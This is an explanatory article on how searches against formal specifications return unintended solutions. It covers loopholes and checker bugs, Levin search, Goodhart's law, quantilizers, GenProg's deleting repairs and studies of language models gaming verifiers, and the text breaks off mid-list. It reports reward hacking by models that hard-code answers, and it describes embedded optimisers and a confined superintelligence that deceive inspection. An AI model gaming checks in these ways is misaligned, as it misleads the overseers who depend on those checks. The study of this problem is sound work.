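# How unrestricted search against a formal specification finds solutions nobody intended

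## What does it mean to search for something that meets a formal specification?

A formal specification is a condition, written in a language with exact rules, that a program, proof or design must meet. Because the rules are exact, a computer can check whether a given object meets the condition and can search for one that does. Computer scientists use this method to generate and repair programs and to find proofs of theorems. But the search returns anything that passes the check, which may not be what the people who wrote the specification had in mind.

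A search against a formal specification has four parts. The candidates are all the objects the search may propose, such as every program in a programming language. The specification is the formal condition a candidate must meet. The checker, or verifier, is the program that decides whether a candidate meets it. The search procedure proposes candidates and returns one that passes or, if the checker gives scores, the one that scores best. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that write code to formal specifications, also distinguishes the specification from the documentation, the ordinary prose that describes what a program is for. No checker can verify that the specification matches the documentation, because the prose has no formal meaning to check against.

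### A sorting routine with half a specification

Suppose someone wants a program to sort lists of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order for every input. The textbook sorting methods meet this condition, but so does a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives a variant that overwrites an array of n elements with the numbers 1 to n. This variant would still meet the specification after the most obvious fix, which is to require the output to be as long as the input.

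In 2025, a language model answered a real task with a program that always returns the empty list. The task, which Bursuc and colleagues took from an older benchmark, was to sort a list and remove its duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. The "occurred once" requirement was presumably meant to forbid duplicates, but it also allows numbers to be left out. A number missing from the result does not occur in it once, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. The model submitted a proof with its program, and the checker accepted both. Any ordered selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

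The one-line specification doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full version: a function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and f(l) is sorted. Neither half is enough alone. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation half, but its output may not be sorted. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course, mistakenly gives the empty list as an answer that would satisfy the permutation half, but the empty list is a permutation only of itself.

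With both conditions in place, a program that meets the specification has only one possible output for any list of numbers. It must return the same elements, each occurring the same number of times, in increasing order. The new condition has to count repeats if the input can contain them. For inputs without repeated elements, *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* uses a simpler test, that every element of either list also occurs in the other. On lists with repeats, that test would accept a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

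A specification that constrains only a program's inputs and outputs leaves other properties, such as running time, unconstrained. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build formally verified software, includes a library of sorted containers. The library's original code finds an element's place by bisection, halving the range at each step. An agent running GPT-5.5 had to supply both the code and the proofs. It replaced bisection with a scan from the start of the list, which is much easier to reason about, and met all 49 specifications. In a list of a million elements, a scan may need a million comparisons, while bisection needs about 20. The specifications covered only inputs and outputs, and limiting running time would have required a formal model of running time that the original library did not have.

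### Three sets and three kinds of failure

The example involves three sets of candidates. Set I contains the intended solutions, set S contains the candidates that meet the specification, and set A contains the candidates that the checker accepts. People want the three sets to be the same.

A candidate that the checker accepts but nobody wanted (in A but not in I) is either a loophole or a false acceptance. A loophole meets the specification as written without being an intended solution, so it is in S but not in I. A false acceptance does not meet the specification, so it is in A but not in S. The empty-list program is a loophole, and the checker is correct to accept it. A program that returns [2, 1] and passes because of a bug in the checker is a false acceptance. So is a program that sorts the ten lists in a test suite and garbles all others, if the specification covers every input and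 the test suite is the checker.

The two failures need different repairs. A correct checker will still pass the empty list because the specification allows it, and rewording the specification will not remove a bug from the checker. The sets can also differ in the opposite direction, when the specification excludes a good program or the checker cannot confirm one. Those errors waste effort and may leave the search with nothing to return, but they do not put an unwanted program into use.

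A third kind of failure concerns what a candidate does after the check. Some programs are themselves searches. A chess program, for example, looks through possible moves for one that leads to a win. A search over programs might return such a program, called an embedded optimiser, with a goal other than the intended one. It could pass every check, perhaps because passing serves its goal, and act on that goal afterwards. The program still lies outside I, so it got through by a loophole or a false acceptance. The usual remedy is to look at what the search returned, notice what is wrong with it and tighten the specification. This kind of failure needs separate treatment because there may be nothing wrong to notice at the time of the check.

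An embedded optimiser's freedom depends on the check. If the checker runs a sorting program on a thousand test lists, the program's behaviour on every other list is unconstrained. If the checker requires a proof that the program meets the full two-part specification for all lists, the program can never return a wrong list, and only things like its running time or its other effects on the machine remain unconstrained. The worry is far-fetched for sorting, but more serious where the task is large and the specification cannot cover everything that matters.

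A candidate that gains acceptance or the top score in any of these three ways is an adversarial optimum. The term does not imply malice.

### What a proof assistant and its kernel do

The strictest checkers in use are proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. People use this software to state definitions and theorems in a formal language and to build proofs that the machine checks. A theorem may be about numbers, or it may state that a particular program sorts every list. *Specifications in Practice* proves this for insertion sort, which places each element in turn into an already ordered list. The proof first shows that inserting one element keeps a list in order and neither loses nor adds anything else. It then extends both facts to the whole routine by induction, going from each list to the list with one more element.

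*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lean builds and checks proofs. A finished proof is a data structure, called the proof term, that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Users rarely write the term themselves. They apply tactics, small programs that each transform the current goal into simpler ones, and the tactics assemble the term. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the term and accepts it only if it is validly constructed under the rules of the logic.

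This division of labour makes a proof assistant attractive as a checker for a search. If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter that the search is enormous, opaque or full of errors. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who write their own checkers for Lean, cites Adam Chlipala, the author of a textbook on certified programming, who calls this property the de Bruijn criterion. A system meets it when it produces proof terms in a small core language, so that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on the proof-checking kernel alone. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write independent versions, which has been an aim of the project since Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013.

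When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, this shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof's validity. Even the most thorough checking procedure the manual recommends leaves five assumptions, including that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the statement contains no human error. The trusted base is all the software, axioms and definitions that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

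### How the searches work

The simplest search is enumeration by length, in which the machine checks every program from shortest to longest until one passes. If a solution exists, enumeration is certain to reach it, but the number of candidates doubles with every added bit. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that the search time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Plain enumeration also has trouble with programs that never halt, since the machine could wait forever for their output.

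Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, avoids that problem by dividing computing time among programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as running all programs in parallel and giving each a fraction 2^(-length) of the total time, where length is measured in bits. The search checks each program's output and halts at the first one that passes. If a program of length l needs time T to produce a passing output and have it checked, the search finishes in at most 2^l · T, because that program receives 2^(-l) of the total time.

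An ordinary computer can do this one program at a time. The version in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) starts with a small budget t, runs each program of length up to log t for at most t · 2^(-length) steps, then doubles t and repeats. This orders candidates by the length of the program that generates them plus the logarithm of its running time. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, Levin (2022) writes this sum as Kt. To find a sorting routine this way, one would search for a program that outputs both a routine and a proof that it meets the specification, and use a proof checker to check the pair.

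Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as the best program for the task, where l is that program's length in bits, and nobody needs to know the program beforehand. But if a 20-bit program takes one second to run, the bound for the search is about twelve days, and for a 30-bit program that takes one second, it is 34 years. The search also needs a fast checker, because it must check the output of every program that halts, and Hutter notes that this output "can be anything".

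Constraint solving with counterexamples avoids much of this waste by learning from failures. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes two alternating phases. In the synthesis phase, a generator proposes a program that meets the specification on a small set of inputs. In the verification phase, a solver looks for any input on which the program violates the specification. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the search ends. Otherwise, that input joins the set and the generator tries again. If the whole specification is "the output is in order", the empty-list program passes at the first attempt, because no input can refute it. If the specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, the list [1] refutes that program. The generator might next propose a program that returns its input unchanged, which [2, 1] would refute. *A Theory of Formal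 Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the component that looks for counterexamples does not have to be able to prove a program correct. When it can't, a program may pass only because the solver missed an input that would have refuted it.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, changes them at random, combines parts of different programs, and retains those that score best. One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty programs and scores each variant by the number of test cases it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

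In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward, and a checker can determine that reward. AlphaProof, built by Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes Lean tactics and loses one point for each, so shorter proofs score higher. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a proof or time runs out. After training on about 80 million formal problems, most of which were machine translations of a much smaller set of informal ones, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers point out that a faulty translation is still a usable exercise, because the system can try to prove or disprove the formal statement as it stands. The reward therefore depends on the formal statement, not the original problem. The checker also shapes future proposals, because methods that earned acceptance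 become more frequent, whether or not anyone wanted them.

### What "unrestricted" means

A search is unrestricted when nothing limits the candidates except the check, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Many practical searches are restricted. Counterexample-guided synthesis, for example, began with partial programs, or "sketches", in which a person writes the skeleton and the machine fills the gaps. A specification for a sorting routine that requires only that the output be in order would accept a program that returns an empty list. If the skeleton allows only swaps of two elements, that program is not among the candidates. Swaps can only rearrange the input, so the skeleton ensures that the output keeps every element, a condition the specification omits.

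A human programmer supplies it too, usually without noticing, because the word "sort" implies it. A language model has learned from human code and will often propose a normal sorting routine first. But the empty-list program is still a candidate, and if the normal routine is hard to prove correct and the empty-list program is easy, the model may well submit the empty-list program.

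## Why would the search return a loophole instead of the intended solution?

A search that stops at the first accepted candidate returns whichever kind it reaches first, so the result depends on how often the search proposes each kind. Let a be the probability that a single proposal is an intended solution and passes the check. Let b be the probability that a single proposal passes wrongly, through a loophole or a false acceptance. A fraction a + b of all proposals then pass, and the wrong share of accepted candidates is

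b / (a + b)

Suppose one proposal in a million passes wrongly (b = 10^-6). On an easy task, one proposal in a hundred might be an intended solution (a = 10^-2). Out of 100 million proposals, about a million would pass rightly and 100 wrongly, so about 0.01% of accepted candidates would be wrong. On a hard task with the same b, a might be one in a billion (10^-9). Out of a billion proposals, about one would pass rightly and 1,000 wrongly, so about 99.9% of accepted candidates would be wrong.

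On an impossible task, such as proving a false statement, a is zero, so every accepted candidate is wrong, no matter how small b is. People often start a search because they don't know whether a task can be done, so loopholes dominate in the cases where an acceptance would be most interesting. A long search gives some warning, because it takes 1/(a + b) proposals on average before one passes, which is about 100 on the easy task and about a million on the hard one.

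In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied SPR and Prophet, two systems that repair a faulty program by trying small changes, called patches, until one passes the program's test suite. For 69 defects in eight large open-source programs, they counted the correct patches and the wrong patches that passed every test. The search spaces contained no correct patch for 45 of the defects. Where correct patches existed, wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common. A system that drew patches at random from such a space and kept the first to pass would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The exception was the PHP interpreter, which had at least ten times as many tests as any of the other programs, and where passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one.

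### What more search changes

If the proposals keep coming from the same distribution, more of them do not change the wrong share. A search that stops at its first acceptance is wrong with probability b/(a + b), whether the acceptance comes early or late. More proposals do raise the chance that at least one wrong candidate passes somewhere along the way. In n tries, that chance is

1 - (1 - b)^n

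With b at one in a million, it is about 0.1% after a thousand tries, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million.

This second figure matters when the checker gives scores and the search keeps the best candidate instead of the first acceptable one. If a loophole scores higher than any intended solution, the search returns it whenever it appears among the n candidates. On the easy task above, stopping at the first acceptance gives a wrong result 0.01% of the time, but keeping the best of a million candidates gives one 63% of the time. If loopholes only tie with intended solutions and the search breaks ties at random, the extra candidates do not cause this increase.

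The share is also constant only for a single task. Over a mixture of tasks, it rises with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which tested language models that wrote short programs. They let each model try again until its program passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the program was correct. Programs accepted on later attempts were wrong more often than those accepted early. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the tasks left after many attempts were hard.

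The size of the effect follows from a simple model that the researchers fitted to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and Llama solves them 13% of the time. The tests catch three-quarters of the wrong programs. By the formula, about 4% of the programs that pass on easy tasks are wrong, compared with 63% on hard ones. Across all tasks, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. After four rejections, the task is almost certainly hard, so a program that passes on the fifth attempt is wrong about 63% of the time.

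For this reason, repeated attempts can do more harm than good. When the researchers counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best policy for each of four models was to give up after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free. When they counted the harm as high enough, the best policy was not to try. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would solve more of these tasks, but any model facing a mixture of easy and hard tasks will show the same pattern.

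Unlike drawing more candidates, widening the set they come from changes a and b. Long and Rinard enlarged their search spaces by letting the systems edit more statements and make more kinds of change. The larger spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer. The extra candidates used up testing time, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one.

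### What training against the checker changes

Reinforcement learning also changes the proposal distribution by making accepted behaviour more frequent. On a single task, this need not favour loopholes. If a model learns only to reproduce whatever the checker accepted, training multiplies a and b by the same factor, so the wrong share stays the same.

Training on many tasks can favor a general exploit over any single correct solution, because one exploit may work on all the tasks, while the solution to a task usually works only on that task. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and on each the model produces a correct solution once in 10,000 tries and a general exploit once in a million. Correct solutions are then 100 times as common as the exploit on every task. But if the model tries each task once, the expected number of times the exploit is accepted across the whole set is 0.001, compared with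 0.0001 for each correct solution. Training therefore reinforces the exploit ten times as often as any single solution, and each time the exploit becomes more likely on all 1,000 tasks. It also becomes more likely on tasks the model cannot solve, where there are no correct solutions for training to reinforce instead.

Skill at solving tasks as intended also carries over between tasks. A model that learns to write loops correctly will solve other problems that need loops, so training raises a on the tasks the model can solve as intended, perhaps faster than it raises b. On tasks it can't solve that way, only b can rise. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on an imperfect checker's verdicts may learn to exploit its weaknesses, but they did not train any models, so their experiments don't measure how strong the effect is. Theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning may also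 learn to exploit weaknesses in their checkers.

### Why short loopholes come first

Enumerating programs by length favors short programs, even though the search has learned nothing. If a loophole is k bits shorter than the shortest intended solution, the search reaches the loophole first and stops there. A search that draws programs at random, each with probability 2^(-length), draws that loophole 2^k times as often as the intended program. If these are the only two programs that pass and the loophole is ten bits shorter, it makes up about 99.9% of the passing draws.

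Ten bits is slightly more than one character of text, at eight bits per character. In Python, an instruction to return an empty list takes nine characters, and one to return the sorted input takes 16 with the built-in sorting routine. That 56-bit difference gives the empty-list program about 7 × 10^16 times the weight. Writing the sorting routine out in full would widen the gap.

In Levin search, a loophole that is k bits shorter than the intended program gets 2^k times as much running time, so the search finds it first unless producing and checking its output takes more than 2^k times as long. Loopholes that skip the work, such as returning an empty list, tend to be fast as well as short.

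The bias towards short programs can also favour the intended solution. Suppose the only check is a suite of a thousand test lists, with the right answer given for each. A program could pass by storing the answers in a table, but the table would be far longer than a general sorting routine, so a search by length would find the routine first. The search finds a loophole first when the specification leaves out a part of the task that takes extra code, such as keeping the elements when the specification is only "the output is in order". When the specification covers the task and only the testing is incomplete, the bias often favours the intended solution. Solomonoff's universal prior, a probability distribution used in the theory of prediction, also gives shorter programs more weight.

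### Siren worlds and Goodhart's law

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) made an early version of this argument with a thought experiment. People have confined an evil superintelligent machine so that it can only design possible futures and show them for approval. Any future they approve comes about exactly as designed. They judge each one by criteria that include their values, their measurements and any clever tests they can think of. Because a whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, the machine can design a "siren world", which looks irresistible under inspection but hides terrible suffering in the parts that nobody examines.

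Armstrong then argues that a search could find a siren world even if no machine designed it. If a siren world can be designed, it is already one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them would eventually find it. In the terms used here, the siren world is a loophole, and a search can find it as long as b is greater than zero.

Armstrong grants that siren worlds may be rare. A siren world has to contain both the suffering and whatever conceals it, which should make it more complex than a future that is simply good. If the search weights worlds by description length, k extra bits of concealment would reduce a siren world's weight by a factor of 2^k. Armstrong is more worried about what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. In one of his examples, one ruler commands puppets that can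 display any amount of happiness, while another leaves real people to live as they like. The puppets can always score higher on a test of visible happiness. Adding more tests does not solve the problem, because the search then selects for whatever passes all of them.

The argument that a high score is a bad sign assumes that whatever raises the score further is different from what people want, or comes at its expense. If the two were merely unrelated among acceptable futures, the highest-scoring one would be no worse on average than any other. Armstrong uses the puppets to argue that the two conflict. His reasoning is plausible for happiness but less convincing for a sorting routine, whose score might simply be its speed.

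Economists and statisticians call a related problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link to the goal behind it, two of which apply directly to loopholes.

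In the extremal form, selecting for a high score leads to cases unlike those in which people saw the measure work. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its tolerance, so the usual relation between its readings and wind damage no longer holds. Ordered output can fail as a measure of sorting in the same way. The programs people write when asked for a sorting routine are nearly always correct if their output is ordered, but most of all possible programs with ordered output do something other than sort.

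In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals exploits the measure, as Armstrong's evil machine does. An embedded optimiser that passed a check so that it could pursue its own goal later would also be an example. The empty-list program doesn't fit this form because it has no goals.

A milder form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, occurs whenever a score equals the true value plus random error. Choosing the highest score then also selects for lucky errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, although in their simple model it is still better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. With some tails, further optimisation becomes useless for the real goal, and with others it becomes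 harmful. A loophole is a rare but very large error, since a program that does none of the work receives full marks.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that the extremal form is hard to anticipate because the change is sharp. The wrong share given by the acceptance formula also changes sharply. With b at one in a million, it is 0.1% when a is one in a thousand, 50% when a is one in a million and 99.9% when a is one in a billion. Someone who had used the search only on tasks where a is one in a thousand would have seen almost nothing go wrong.

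### Objections

A search can return a loophole without an adversary, even if it only applies random mutations or tries programs in order of length. The formula counts every candidate that passes, including loopholes nobody designed. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form likewise requires only selection. Some of the worst cases are less likely without an adversary, however. Candidates that skip an unspecified part of the task are common, but a candidate that hides its faults from every likely test is rare unless an adversary builds it. An adversary in the system, such as a proposer with goals of its own, would raise b.

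Learned proposers give a stronger reason for doubt. A model trained on human work proposes human-like solutions, which raises a and lowers b compared with random search. Long and Rinard's results show how much this can help. In the standard search spaces, 19 of the 69 defects had a correct patch. SPR, which orders its patches by hand-written rules, reached a correct patch before any wrong patch that passed the tests for 11 of the 19. Prophet, which orders them by features learned from successful human patches, did so for 15. Random order would usually have produced a wrong patch, because so many wrong patches passed the tests.

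However, no ordering could help with the other 50 defects, because those spaces contained no correct patch for them. A learned proposer would also have to improve the ratio of a to b by a factor of about 100,000 to bring the wrong share on the hard task from 99.9% to 1%. Human examples are likely to be least useful on problems that no human has solved. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had a higher wrong share on the same tasks and tests, mostly where the tests were poor. Better proposers therefore shift the problem to harder tasks, which people tend to give them.

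The most complete fix is to make b zero. If the specification describes exactly what people want and the checker never passes a candidate that violates it, every accepted candidate is an intended solution, however hard the task or long the search. If the task is impossible, the search correctly returns nothing. Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which produce no false positives, and restrict their pessimistic conclusions to imperfect checkers such as unit tests.

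This objection is correct but incomplete, because hard tasks require b to be almost exactly zero. If a is one in a billion, b must be below about one in 100 billion to keep the wrong share under 1%. The formula also counts loopholes, such as a correct sorting routine that is too slow to use, and even a perfect checker passes these. Whether real specifications and proof checkers bring b close enough to zero depends on the task and the software.

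### Searching less hard

Another option is to accept that b is above zero and limit the optimisation. Armstrong suggested choosing at random among the futures that people would judge good enough, or taking the first such future, instead of the one with the highest score. He also considered restricting the candidates to those defined by 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already regard as important. This would give about 33 million futures, probably too few to include a marketing world.

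*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more exact proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and approaches ordinary optimisation as q approaches zero.

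The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If no action has negative harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is a loophole, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a loophole with probability at most one in 10,000, even if loopholes have the highest scores. In that case, choosing the best of a million samples from the same distribution would give a loophole 63% of the time.

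*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, very good and very bad surprises could cancel out across the base distribution, and the quantilizer might select only the bad ones. With it, no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If surprises can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit on how bad they can be, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization.

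Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. He gave ordinary reinforcement learners a flawed score, such as how far a hopping robot leans forward instead of how well it travels. The learners exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers based on human demonstrations did better than these learners every time. They clearly beat simple imitation only with the hopping robot, where q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

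The protection reduces performance, because the same limit applies to good actions. If an intended solution makes up one in a billion proposals, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability at most one in ten million. A smaller q would make that solution more likely, but would loosen the bound on harm at the same rate. A search that draws candidates from a fixed distribution and stops at the first acceptance is already a quantilizer, with q equal to a + b. The bound is useful on the easy task, where q is about 0.01. On the hard task, q is about one in a million, so the bound is a million times the base distribution's harm, which gives no protection against a loophole that makes up one in a million proposals.

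Repeated choices weaken the bound further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.01, one choice can make an action 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and two successive choices can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. The result also depends on someone supplying a base distribution that is already safe. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

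## How have program synthesis and repair tools met a specification without doing the task?

The evolutionary repair tool GenProg "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Its developers also ran it on 105 defects in real programs, such as the PHP interpreter, the image library libtiff and the compression tool gzip, and reported that it repaired 55 of them. GenProg's score counted only passed tests, and usually just one test failed at the start. Partial progress therefore did not raise the score, so the evolutionary search could easily become random.

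*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) retested the reported patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. It called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Defects with a correct patch |
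|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

GenProg accepted 304 patches that gave wrong outputs on its own test inputs, because many of the test scripts did not check the output. Of the 78 scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is zero if it reports no error. For PHP, the script that judged the tests was itself a PHP program running on the patched interpreter, so a patch could make it crash, and GenProg's test software counted some crashes as passes. If the specification is "correct output on every test input", these 304 patches were false acceptances. Another 105 patches met that specification without repairing anything, so they were loopholes.

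Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted functionality, although the code often looked more complicated. Deletion worked because the test that exposed the defect was often the only one that used the feature, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without breaking other tests. In one case, a libtiff check against integer overflow sometimes fired when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. Human programmers can work with such limited test suites because they know what the feature is for and want to keep it.

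To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three of them, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, it produced none. Either GenProg had no correct patches to find, or it had no efficient way of reaching them. Long and Rinard likewise concluded that the search spaces of these three tools held very few correct patches.

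*Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that researchers seldom measured whether patches were correct before studies of this kind. Several groups have since built tools that generate extra test inputs, and others have trained models to predict whether a patch that passes the available tests is correct.

### Candidates that break or detect the test

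A candidate program that runs during its own test may be able to interfere with the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a GenProg experiment that scored programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. One variant deleted the files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so every variant in the population received a perfect score.

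In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Designs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying, mutating programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population still began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication,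 but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

The collection's editors selected 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how common such results are. In most of the stories, the researchers found a fix. In one exception, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the search found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

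### Language models that list the answers

Many language models now learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and sets the reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models find general rules or only satisfy the check. Each task described a set of trains, including the colours of their cars, and labelled each train eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a short logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

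The usual check for such tasks, which the researchers call extensional verification, applies the rule to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. A list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" passes this check without explaining anything. Some models wrote such lists openly. Others wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition only listed particular cars, such as "has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

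To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues used a method called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. It checks the same answer twice, on the original task and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same properties. A rule about red cars gives the right labels both times, but a list that mentions train 0 fails on the copy, which has no train of that name. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The method needs only the answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

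Each of 14 models received 1,000 tasks, and one model was run at three levels of reasoning effort. The hardest quarter contained 250 tasks.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
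| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | 0–2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 2–7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 74% of the hardest tasks. With the original check alone, it would have scored about 77% on those tasks and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 found real rules far more often. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini find more real rules, but its shortcuts increased faster. Among its answers that passed the original check on the hardest tasks, none were shortcuts at low effort, about 24% were at medium effort and about 35% were at high effort.

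Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Only such models took shortcuts in their results, but the two Olmo 3 models had the same kind of training and took none. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Ministral models took no shortcuts, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because only about half of their answers were syntactically valid. A comparison within the Olmo family is more informative, because Olmo 3.1 32B was trained with verifiable rewards for longer than Olmo 3 32B and took 13 shortcuts.

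The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these tasks, with identical settings except for the check that determined the reward. With the original check, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250 of 500. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or puzzles.

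Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by all its properties would pass both checks, even though it would also be a list of cases.

### How a verified program can be worthless

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every possible input. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, divide a specification into two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the result. The verifier turns the program and its specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and tries to prove them automatically. In Lean, the author states the same guarantee as a theorem about the program and supplies a proof.

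A program can pass this kind of check and still be useless in at least three ways:

- The postcondition may be too weak. If it requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns zero meets it. The extreme case is the postcondition "true", which every result satisfies.
- The preconditions may contradict each other. The specification promises a good result only for inputs that meet the precondition. If a list must be empty and also have at least one element, no input qualifies, and the verifier accepts any program at all.
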